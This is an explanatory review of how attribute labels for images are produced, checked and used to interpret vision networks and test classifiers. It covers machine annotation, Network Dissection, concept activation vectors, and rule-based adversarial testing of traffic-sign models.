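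Many of the mistakes also come from an unclear definition. Hrynenko and colleagues decided that only living people count, but the prompt they printed doesn't include that rule. A model that reports the gender of a marble statue has identified the image correctly but applied the term more broadly than they intended, much as CelebA's annotators may have done with "Bald". A better prompt might remove some of these errors, just as a written rule does for human annotators.

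Hrynenko and colleagues re-examined only cases in which the person said "absent" and the models agreed on "present". They didn't check the reverse case or photographs on which the models disagreed. The results therefore show that people miss things that models can find, but not that the models' labels are better overall. Because the datasets differ, we also can't infer how much the CUB, CelebA or Shapes3D figures would improve with these models.

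### Labels attached to parts

In another approach, people mark where the parts are and a language model describes them. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* starts from existing photographs of 70 CUB species in which people had outlined 11 parts, such as the left wing and the right eye. It merges these parts into eight. For each part, the researchers then grouped the species that look alike, and all the species in a group share one set of GPT-5's descriptions. For example, the ivory gull and the California gull share a group for white heads.

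The outlines are image-level labels, because a person drew them on each photograph. The attributes inside them are class-level, because they depend on the species and not on what the photograph shows. A streaked young gull would get a carefully drawn head outline and the description "crisp white forehead plane". The paper reports manual checks for attributes attached to the wrong part and for errors in randomly chosen samples, but gives no error rate.

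Unlike CUB's own labels, these labels can be used to test whether a model can find the region that a description refers to. The researchers measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. In one setting, a model built on an image network called DINOv3 scored 66.8% for species it had trained on and 25.7% for new ones. This drop could mean that the model had learned which species have which descriptions instead of what the descriptions mean. But a model built on the older DINOv2 rose from 39.1% to 43.7%, so the drop isn't general.

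### When one model sets the standard for another

Machine labels can cover attributes that nobody has annotated. For *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) built a vocabulary of 3,011 visual concepts, from colours and textures to actions, and marked the matching pixels in 1,000 images. They reused 18,038 outlines from existing datasets. Software produced the other 13,395, mostly for things that earlier datasets don't outline. Paying people to draw these would be hard to fund.

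The drawback is that the annotating model's labels now define the attribute. Suppose a machine annotator is right about "striped tail" in 90% of photographs, and a new model matches its labels 95% of the time. The new model's true accuracy could be anything from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the disagreements are the annotator's mistakes. A model that corrected half of those mistakes and otherwise matched the annotator's labels would score five points lower than one that copied every mistake. And if both models infer the stripes from the bird's head, the new model will score high and the comparison won't reveal the error. Narrowing the range requires labels from another source, not more labels from the same annotator.

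Chen and colleagues use outlines of concepts to test whether a model's internal evidence for a word lies in the right part of the picture. Several tools propose outlines for each concept, and three vision-language models (Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) each pick the best one or reject them all. They keep an outline only if at least two models choose it. One of these judges, InternVL3.5-8B, is also among the models tested. Chen and colleagues respond that the judges only choose among outlines drawn by other tools, and that a majority vote limits any one judge's influence.

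This answers part of the objection. InternVL3.5-8B came second overall on both measures, and first on one of them for colours and other simple properties. But the Qwen models, whose family also supplied a judge, didn't do especially well overall. A more serious concern is that some of the proposed outlines are made from the attention maps of vision-language models, which show where a model concentrates its processing. These outlines were chosen most often for colours, edges and curves. For such concepts, the test partly measures whether one model attends to the same places as another.

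Even by this standard, the best model tested pointed to the right region only 38.7% of the time. Attention is an imperfect record of what a model uses, but this result is a reason not to assume a model used the tail when it correctly answers "yes" to "striped tail".

### Machine labels with human checks

People can check a sample of the machine's labels to estimate how good the rest are. Chen and colleagues had three people rate 500 of their judges' decisions on a five-point scale. The ratings were positive in 82.6% of cases, neutral in 4.7% and negative in 12.7%. Approval was highest for objects and their parts, at 84.9%, and about 79% for colours and textures, which make up most attribute lists. Where people disagreed with the judges, 56% of cases were good outlines that the judges had rejected, and 44% were bad ones that they had accepted. This split only slightly supports Chen and colleagues'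 description of their procedure as conservative.

These checks measured the errors but didn't remove them. Reviewers could do both by checking the photographs with conflicts in the VISPR study. To find the missing age-group labels, they would review 523 photographs instead of 8,000 and correct nearly two in three. In the same review for gender, they would correct fewer than one in five. They would also need to check a random sample, because this method can't find mistakes that the models and the human annotator share.

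The sample doesn't have to be large. If about 90% of an attribute's yes labels are correct, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

checks. For all 112 bird attributes that's about 15,500 answers, or 3% of the 537,600 labels in the training set that Debole and colleagues used. Estimating how often the machine misses an attribute takes further checks among the no labels, and for a rare attribute many of them. The people doing this should answer before they see the machine's label, and they shouldn't be told the species.

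## How does the labelled dataset limit what an explanation can say?

Researchers also use attribute labels to explain classifiers that were trained without them. They run a set of labelled images, called a probe dataset, through the trained network and look for parts of the network that respond to the labelled attributes. These explanations can only include attributes that somebody labelled, and any link found between an attribute and a class may hold only for the probe images.

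### Naming units with Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to name the individual units of a convolutional network. For each image, a unit produces a coarse grid of activations, one per region, so the researchers could compare where the unit responds with where an attribute appears.

The Broden dataset combines five existing datasets to provide the pixel labels this method requires. Its 1,197 attributes cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark a region of an image, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

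The method has five steps for each unit:

1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Find the threshold that these activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled picture and mark the area above the threshold. For unit $k$ and picture $x$, this area is $M_k(x)$.
4. For each attribute $c$, compare the marked areas with the labelled areas $L_c(x)$ by computing the intersection over union:

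$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

5. Name the unit after the attribute with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide in every picture and 0 if they never overlap. The sums include only pictures that have labels of the same kind, such as textures.

The 0.5% threshold rules out some names. If a colour covers a share $p$ of all pixels, and $p$ is above 0.005, its score can't exceed about $0.005/p$. For a colour that covers 20% of the pixels, the maximum is 0.025, so no unit could be named after that colour, even one that responds to nothing else.

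### When the right name is missing

Suppose a unit responds to octagonal plates, but the concept set has no attribute for that shape. Suppose also that the probe images have a million pixels in total, and the unit's activation is above its threshold on 5,000 of them.

| Attribute | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the unit | Combined area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic sign | 20,000 | 4,500 | 20,500 | 0.22 |
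| red | 40,000 | 4,000 | 41,000 | 0.10 |
| pole | 10,000 | 200 | 14,800 | 0.01 |
| *not in the set:* octagonal | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 0.82 |

The unit gets the name "traffic sign". Its score of 0.22 wouldn't arouse suspicion, since the units on Bau and colleagues' project page score between about 0.09 and 0.29. But the unit stays below its threshold on 15,500 of the 20,000 traffic-sign pixels. Anyone who trusts the name will wrongly expect the unit to respond to speed-limit signs. If the set also lacked "traffic sign", the unit would get the name "red".

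Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches something absent from Broden. But such a unit can also score well enough to get a misleading name. This may have happened to a unit that the method called "crosswalk" and a person had described as "horizontal lines".

They also asked crowd workers whether each name described most of the image patches that activated the unit most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the workers accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the names and 82% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues blame Broden's limited colours and textures for the poor first-layer result.

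The names aren't arbitrary, though. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of units but preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different attributes matched fell by 80%. If 1,197 attributes were enough to find a match for anything, the mixtures would have matched as many as the original units did.

Some researchers use this number to measure how interpretable a network is. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) uses it to evaluate a training method that encourages groups of units to respond to the same area. A unit that detects something Broden has no label for either adds nothing to the number or is counted under the wrong attribute, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

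Later methods combine labelled attributes. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes methods that name a unit "cat OR dog" or "3 × dog + 2 × cat". For the octagon unit, "traffic sign AND red" would be more accurate than either label alone, but it would still include the round no-entry sign.

### Two probe datasets, two explanations

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much an explanation depends on the probe images. They used three methods to explain one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two parts of Broden, with 19,733 images from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal.

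The first method fits a weighted sum of the labelled attributes to the network's predictions. For a hockey arena, the most important attributes included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a corn field, ADE20k gave "field" and "plant", while the Pascal list included "tire" and "dog".

The second method was Network Dissection. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to name 123 units with both datasets, and 60 of them got very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A unit can respond to several unrelated things, so both names could in principle be right. But when they checked the name from one dataset on the other, it usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off.

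For the third method, they trained concept activation vectors for 32 attributes on each dataset. The vectors separated images with the attribute from images without it fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same attribute were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the images are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The similarity figure needs a baseline, because vectors trained on two random halves of one dataset would also differ somewhat. Testing each vector on the other dataset would also help, since two quite different vectors can both separate the same images. The scene explanations don't have this problem, because "ice rink" and "road" are plainly different reasons for recognising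 a hockey arena.

They recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few large datasets have attribute labels. An analyst without a suitable dataset can at least repeat the explanation with another dataset and distrust any part of it that changes.

### Attributes that are harder to learn than the class

If a network is explained as recognising bathrooms by their bathtubs, we would expect it to detect bathtubs well. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers to predict the attributes from the activations of a general-purpose image network. They scored the classifiers with normalised average precision, which is high when images with the attribute rank above the rest. The normalisation treats every attribute as if it were as rare as a class.

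The median score was 7.6% for Broden's attributes and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for CUB's attributes and 65.9% for the species.

The adjustment for rarity makes the attribute scores look worse than they would in normal use. Consider a detector that finds 90% of striped tails and also wrongly detects stripes on 5% of other birds. If a fifth of the birds have striped tails, 82% of its detections are correct. If only one bird in 200 does, 8% are. The class scores are adjusted in the same way, so the adjustment doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the class scores come from a network trained to recognise those classes, which gives them an advantage. For scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues also predicted the attributes from a scene network's activations, and found no significant difference.

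For each of ten scene classes, at least one of the five most important attributes in the explanations was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8%, "countertop" 12.6%, "bathtub" 11.1% and "screen door" 9.6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can't be correct unless its attributes are easy to learn. This is slightly overstated, because several weak clues can together give a reliable answer. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, so a network could recognise bathrooms from several fixtures that it detects poorly. Still, a low score for "screen door" is a good reason to check whether the network detects screen doors at all before using them to explain its answer.

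### How many attributes people can use

Readers of an explanation also have to recognise its attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each ten images. Participants ticked the attributes they could see, and the interface calculated a score for each of four classes from their answers. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of a list of attributes.

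| Explanation | Share of present attributes that people recognised | Median time per image | Network's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the attribute groups, the last column gives the share of images on which the network's class got the highest score from the participants' ticks. The researchers had selected images for which the correct attributes lead to that class, so a participant who recognised every attribute correctly would have scored 100%. Many participants fell far short even with eight attributes, and the explanations were barely more useful than example images.

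Participants also chose how many attributes they would prefer in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each length match the network's prediction. Of the participants, 28% chose eight attributes, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 attributes is the upper limit.

This limit rests mostly on preference. Nobody tried to use an explanation with 64 attributes. Going from eight to 32 hardly changed how often people identified the class, but it more than doubled the time they needed, and they missed more attributes. These results support short explanations more than they support a limit of exactly 32. Developers looking for a fault might accept longer lists than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

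The limit applies to each explanation, so the concept set can contain thousands of attributes as long as each explanation shows only a few.

### Which examples define a concept activation vector

A concept activation vector depends on the images without the attribute as much as on those with it. Suppose an analyst trains a vector for "octagonal" on photographs of stop signs. If the negative examples are street scenes without signs, the vector may point towards traffic signs in general. If the negative examples are round red signs, the vector has to capture the shape or the lettering.

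*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) used the Derm7pt skin images to train vectors for clinical attributes in a network that detects melanoma. With random images as negative examples, the vectors were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images in which the attribute was labelled absent.

But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Both vectors had the same negatives, images without vascular structures, so each could separate its examples partly by detecting any vascular structure, regular or not. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither choice of negatives gave vectors they could interpret. Using irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones would test the difference more directly.

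Elements, a program written for controlled experiments, draws several small shapes per image and varies their colour, texture, size and position. In one experiment, the examples of "red" had red shapes only on the left. In a convolutional layer, the vector for "red" has one block of numbers for each position in the image, and the magnitude of a block shows how much that position matters. The blocks on the right were close to zero, so the vector represented "red on the left".

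An analyst could make this mistake if an object usually appears in the same place in the probe images. In the melanoma data, the vector for "dark borders" mostly depended on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the vector more accurate, but it still depended mainly on one side.

The other two problems that Nicolson and colleagues studied don't come from the choice of example images. One is entanglement, where a vector represents two attributes. They produced it by changing the network's training data so that only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which it hadn't when colour and shape were independent. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour.

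That result doesn't show that the network ignores red, because every red shape in its training data was a triangle. As with other attributes that occur together, only images that separate red from triangles, such as images of red striped squares, would show whether it does.

The other problem is that vectors for the same attribute can give opposite answers in different layers. For the class "solid red squares", "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the probes in both layers were over 93% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement across layers with

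$$S = |2(q - 0.5)|,$$

where $q$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above its value for random vectors. If three layers out of four agree, $S$ is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the individual scores were 0.5 or lower. An analyst who tests a single layer wouldn't notice this, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

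### Checking the name of a neuron

Many newer methods use language models or vision-language models to write descriptions of neurons, and these descriptions need to be scored. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two tests for the scoring methods. One test adds false "yes" labels for an attribute to random images, and the other removes some of the true "yes" labels. If the attribute describes the neuron well, its score should fall in both tests.

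Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the 100 octagonal signs in a dataset. If 100 other images are also labelled "octagonal", the intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. But a score computed only on the images that activate the neuron stays at 1, because all of them still have the label. Such a score can't show that a name is too general, such as "traffic sign" for this neuron.

We can check a neuron's description against a true label only if we know what the neuron should detect. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that this standard comparison works only in the final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. For the layer before it, the paper measures whether a neuron activates as its description predicts.

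A related approach is to generate pictures that fit a proposed name and check whether the neuron responds to them. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a neuron's score for a proposed name $k$ is

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{r_k - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}},$$

where $r_k$ is the neuron's average activation on pictures generated for that name, and $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest such averages for any name in the list.

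This removes the need for labelled photographs, but the score still depends on the list. Suppose the octagon unit has an average activation of 3 for "traffic sign", 1 for "red" and 0 for "pole". "Traffic sign" gets a perfect score of 1. If someone adds "octagonal plate" and the unit's average activation on its pictures is 9, the score of "traffic sign" drops to 0.33. A score of 1 therefore means only that no other name on the list had a higher average activation.

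*LINE* (2026) replaces the fixed list with names that a language model proposes over several rounds, and scores each name by the neuron's response to generated pictures. It can still only find names that the language model proposes and the image generator can draw. The generator might also draw a stop sign every time it is prompted for an octagonal plate, in which case the score couldn't show whether the neuron responds to the shape, the colour or the lettering.

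### Discovering attributes instead of prescribing them

Researchers can also look for a network's own features first and worry about names later. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$z \approx \sum_k u_k v_k, \quad \text{with most } u_k = 0.$$

The directions $v_k$ are the discovered features, and finding them requires no attribute labels.

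*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds such features into an image classifier. The classifier has 8,192 or 16,384 of them per layer, and only the 8, 16 or 32 strongest are active at each position. It computes the class from the active features alone, and their contributions add up exactly to the class score. Building in the features lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

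Earlier work scored discovered features by how well they overlap with object parts that people had outlined. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show that this can give low scores to features that a person can easily identify. One of their features responds to the masts of ships, which the annotators hadn't outlined. Another responds to the blaze on a dog's face, a marking smaller than any of the outlined parts.

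Their alternative measures whether a feature responds to similar things in different images. It uses the image network DINOv2 to describe the areas that activate the feature, calculates how similar these descriptions are, and subtracts the similarity for random areas. The discovered features scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary units of the same kind of network. This measure avoids the limits of human annotation, but what counts as similar depends on DINOv2.

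In one study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that activated a feature most strongly and rated how easy the feature was to interpret on a five-point scale. They rated the discovered features as much easier to interpret than ordinary units. These ratings show that the volunteers thought they could see a meaning, but not whether they had identified the right one.

Discovered features are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used them to examine a basketball photograph that their model had classified as volleyball. They found four features that supported both classes, including a ball, jerseys and limbs. An analyst with a prescribed list of attributes could have found these only if the list included them.

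Adding names brings back the original problem. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues matched these features to common English words using CLIP, the ball and the jerseys got suitable names. But the feature they describe as "limbs" became "flexible", and "person with shirt" became "rugby". These were the best of the top three suggestions for each feature.

Prescribed attributes are still needed to answer a specific question, such as whether a network detects octagons. The autoencoder may not have a separate feature for octagons, and if it does, confirming this requires labelled images of octagons.

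### Do people notice an imprecise explanation?

If a feature has no name, people have to work out its meaning from example images, which may only loosely match the picture being explained. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people react to such loose matches. She told 33 participants that an AI system had classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. She explained each decision with five image snippets that supposedly represented what the system had seen. Müller had chosen the snippets herself, without using an AI system, so that she could control how well they matched.

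For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, for instance, the snippets could show people walking on tracks, people doing various things on tracks, people standing on tracks, people walking in various places, or people in similar clothes. Participants rated how well the system had done its job from 0 to 100.

| Snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Same action, same relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
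| Various actions, same relation | 54.8 |
| Wrong action, same relation | 56.6 |
| Same action, various relations | 39.9 |
| Only clothing or another surface detail matches | 31.9 |

The relation to the tracks matters most for safety, and participants clearly noticed when the snippets got it wrong. But they rated snippets with varied actions no higher than snippets with a consistently wrong action. Müller had expected them to prefer the varied actions, which suggest that the system has learned the general idea of being on the tracks. Participants who mentioned the variety mostly saw it as a fault.

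Participants' ratings also depended strongly on whether they agreed with the system's decision. Even irrelevant snippets got average ratings of 44 to 51 when participants agreed, while precise snippets got only 33 to 41 when they disagreed. This is partly reasonable because participants were rating the system's overall performance, but it means they may not criticise a poor explanation when the answer looks right.

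The study used snippets without names, so its results may not apply to explanations that list attributes in words. Müller suggests that a short phrase such as "being on tracks" could help people see what varied snippets have in common.

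## Can attribute labels serve as a specification that a model is tested against?

Named neurons and concept activation vectors describe what a network has learned, but attribute labels can also help specify what it should have learned. For example, one specification is that the network should answer "stop sign" whenever an image shows a red, octagonal plate. A tester can then search for images on which the network breaks this rule, including images that nobody has labelled with a class.

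### How a rule becomes a search

A traffic-sign network outputs a score for "stop sign" but none for "red" or "octagonal". The test therefore needs a predicate for each attribute, which is a function that takes an image and returns a truth value. An attribute probe can do this, but its output is a number between 0 and 1, so the rule needs a logic that can handle graded truth. Dankworth and colleagues use a fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If we read "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", the truth value of the stop-sign rule is

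$$\max\big(1-\min(\text{red},\ \text{octagonal}),\ \text{stop sign}\big).$$

The table applies this to three versions of one photograph of a stop sign, with invented values.

| Photograph | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| altered, class lost | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| altered, class and shape lost | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

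The second version breaks the rule. The network also misses the stop sign in the third version, but this doesn't break the rule because the probe no longer detects an octagon.

To find a version like the second, a program calculates how the rule's truth value changes with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels in many small steps to lower it. This method, projected gradient descent (PGD), keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Dankworth and colleagues set that distance to 0.3 after trying several values on handwritten digits. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a mid-grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can become (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which is plainly red. The search can therefore change the plate's colour as well as the network's output.

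An ordinary attack succeeds when the network no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. An attack on the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" succeeds only if the probes also still detect red and octagonal. This extra condition never increases the number of outputs that count as a success, and usually reduces it. Testing the reversed rule, "stop sign implies octagonal", can find a different kind of failure, in which the network still classifies an image as a stop sign but the probe doesn't detect an octagon.

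### Three sources of predicates

The result of testing a model against attribute labels depends on where the attribute values come from. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate detector for each attribute. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) gets the values by comparing a network's activations with captions. Dankworth and colleagues train probes on artificial pictures.

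| | Zhang and colleagues | Mangal and colleagues | Dankworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute values come from | separate networks | the tested network's activations, translated for CLIP | linear probes on the tested network's activations |
| Human input | hand-chosen attributes and rules | captions, and image labels for choosing the rules | a drawing program and hand-written rules |
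| Use of the rules | to correct the predicted class | to check a region of activations with a solver | to search for images that break them |

### Hand-built detectors

CARE covers 12 German road signs. One network predicts the sign, and 20 others each detect one attribute that Zhang and colleagues chose by hand. Twelve attributes, such as "octagon" and "left arrow", each belong to only one sign and imply that sign. The other eight are shared between signs, and each sign implies the shared attributes it has. For example, "do not enter" implies "circle". Another 14 rules link attributes to each other, such as "octagon implies polygon", which brings the total to 58 rules.

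The rules serve to correct the network's answer, not to test it. For a complete set of yes-or-no answers $t$, the system computes

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\, f(t)\Big),$$

where $f(t)$ is 1 if the answers satisfy rule $f$ and 0 otherwise, $w_f$ is the rule's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The networks' own predictions enter the sum too, with a weight of $\log(z/(1-z))$ for a predicted probability of $z$. Suppose an attack has lowered the probability of "stop sign" to 0.30, the octagon detector still gives 0.95, and "octagon implies stop sign" has a weight of 2. The corrected probability of "stop sign" is then 0.71. With many rules the exact calculation takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues train another network to approximate it.

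If the octagon detector learned from photographs labelled by type of sign, it may detect the lettering instead of the shape. The correction would still work, but it wouldn't show that anything in the system recognises octagons.

Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit with certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly and whose classification provably stays the same after any change up to a given size. (The size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.) On traffic signs the gain was small. At a size of 0.4, certified accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best alternative, or about five more of the 486 test photographs. At 0.6 and 0.9 there was no difference.

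The gain was much larger on the animal photographs in AwA2, where certified accuracy at a size of 2.0 rose from 36.0% to 61.8%. For this dataset, the system had 85 attribute detectors and 1,590 rules, based on the class-level table of animals and a hierarchy of animal groups. To check that the rules mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning step with a linear layer, which did much worse. One row of results for this layer is identical to a row for a different comparison system, possibly because of a copying error.

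### Attributes read through CLIP

Mangal and colleagues created a specification language called Con-spec, whose basic statement compares two attributes. For example, one rule requires that if the network predicts "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears. Comparing attributes avoids having to choose the CLIP score at which an attribute counts as present.

The tested network has 512 activations in its last layer before the class scores. A fitted matrix and offset turn these activations into an estimate of CLIP's representation of the same image. The strength of "wheels" is the cosine similarity between this estimate and the average of CLIP's representations of several captions about wheels. Nobody has to label images for this step, but CLIP's mistakes carry over to the predicates, and Debole and colleagues found many mistakes when they compared CLIP's attribute scores with human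 labels.

Human labels are used to choose the rules. The test images come from RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in 10 classes, such as trucks, cars and ships. Mangal and colleagues describe its labels for 18 attributes as manual and specific to each image. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), which introduced the dataset, every image has a yes-or-no label for each of the 18 attributes, and a mask shows where each present attribute is. Seven attributes, such as "metallic" and "tall", describe the whole object, so their masks cover all of it.

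Mangal and colleagues called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For each class, they wrote one rule for every pair of a relevant and an irrelevant attribute. Trucks have 6 relevant and 12 irrelevant attributes, which gives 72 rules. The ten classes together have 522 rules.

This turns image-level labels back into statements about the class. Because "text" is relevant to trucks, the network should detect text more strongly than a tail in every truck image. Yet up to 30% of the trucks may show no lettering. The truck rules about text held less often than the others, and in some of those failures the network could have described the photograph correctly.

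Mangal and colleagues tested the network only against rules that held on more than 95% of the training images, since these were more likely to be meaningful. This filter removes rules about attributes that CLIP detects poorly, but it would also remove any rule that the network often violates.

Mangal and colleagues gave the remaining rules to a solver, which can prove that no violation exists in a given region, instead of searching pixel by pixel. For trucks, the largest region allowed each activation to take any value between its lowest and highest among images that the network classifies as trucks. Many combinations of such values correspond to no real image, so a violation found there may never occur in practice. They conclude that the rules hold only in small regions, some of which contained a single valid input. A proof that wheels outrank ears is about two directions in CLIP's representation,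 and they say that such a proof is only as sound as the method of reading the attributes.

### Probes trained on impossible signs

Dankworth and colleagues wrote a program that draws traffic signs, and used 7,227 of its pictures to train their attribute probes. Each picture combines one attribute from each of three groups on a random background:

- **Shape:** triangle, inverted triangle, circle, octagon or diamond.
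- **Colour:** red, blue, yellow with a white border, white with a red border, or white with black symbols.
- **Symbol:** the usual figures and lettering on signs, such as "STOP", a speed limit, a snowflake or two cars side by side.

The program can generate signs that don't follow traffic law, so the set includes a blue diamond that says STOP and a yellow triangle with a limit of 100 km/h. Dankworth and colleagues included such pictures to separate attributes that always occur together on real signs. For example, a probe meant to detect octagons that instead detects the word STOP would mislabel the blue diamond as an octagon.

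Dankworth and colleagues also mixed some of the original photographs into the probes' training data to reduce the effect of switching from drawings to photographs. But they report the probes' accuracy on drawings, so it is uncertain how well the separation of shape and lettering carries over to photographs.

Their appendix lists eight rules for signs, mostly written as equivalences. A sign is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal, red and says STOP. A 50 km/h limit sign is a white circle with a red border and the number 50. An equivalence is stricter than the rule at the start of this part because it also requires every stop sign to have all three attributes. A network that correctly recognises a stop sign with snow over the lettering therefore violates the equivalence.

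### What retraining with the rules achieved

Dankworth and colleagues then used the rule-breaking images to improve the networks. They retrained each network on equal numbers of ordinary images and images altered by one of three attacks: standard PGD, which is designed only to change the class; an attack that makes images break the rules; and, as a control, an attack that makes images satisfy the rules better. They repeated this five times for each of five kinds of network.

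In a second experiment they added a false clue to the photographs, a small rectangle at the left edge with a different colour for each class. A network can learn to classify by the rectangle's colour and ignore the sign. The table gives the F1 score for the predicted class on the original data, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Network | Before retraining | Standard attack | Rule-breaking attack | Rule-satisfying attack |
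|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 ± 0.006 | 0.973 ± 0.001 | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 0.964 ± 0.004 |
| M3 | 0.985 ± 0.016 | 0.993 ± 0.001 | 0.993 ± 0.001 | 0.990 ± 0.002 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 ± 0.114 | 0.907 ± 0.013 | 0.927 ± 0.022 | 0.919 ± 0.020 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 ± 0.007 | 0.932 ± 0.007 | 0.939 ± 0.004 | 0.930 ± 0.006 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 ± 0.001 | 0.990 ± 0.001 | 0.992 ± 0.004 | 0.992 ± 0.002 |
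| *With the false clue:* LeNet-5 | 0.522 ± 0.053 | 0.965 ± 0.007 | 0.965 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.004 |
| M3 | 0.989 ± 0.002 | 0.989 ± 0.001 | 0.989 ± 0.004 | 0.989 ± 0.002 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 ± 0.035 | 0.861 ± 0.050 | 0.881 ± 0.041 | 0.862 ± 0.050 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 ± 0.025 | 0.926 ± 0.008 | 0.939 ± 0.007 | 0.925 ± 0.011 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 ± 0.002 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 0.993 ± 0.002 | 0.991 ± 0.003 |

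Retraining helped a lot, but the choice of attack used to produce the images made little difference. With the false clue, the transformer's score rose from 0.132 to 0.926 with the standard attack and to 0.939 with the rule-breaking one, while the control reached 0.925. Part of the improvement may come from more training alone. Retraining a network on unaltered photographs would have tested this.

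Dankworth and colleagues report a significant advantage over the standard attack for most networks trained with the false clue. The spread across five runs per network supports only a small advantage for the transformer, where the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. The difference is 1.1 times its standard error for VGG-16 and 0.7 times for ResNet-8, so both could easily be chance, and the other two networks show no difference.

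Rule-based retraining was less effective than standard retraining against standard attacks. On images altered by standard PGD, the transformer scored 0.689 after rule-based retraining and 0.866 after standard retraining, while M3 scored 0.788 and 0.935. Standard retraining had an advantage in this comparison because it had used the same kind of image. Without any retraining, no sign network scored above 0.114.

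### A rule with a missing attribute

The list also includes the rule that a sign is "no entry" if and only if it is a circle and white with a red border. Every speed-limit sign fits this description, and so do the two no-overtaking signs. The rules therefore require a 50 km/h sign to be both "speed limit 50" and "no entry", but the network can give only one answer. Dankworth and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, but it follows from the rules as printed.

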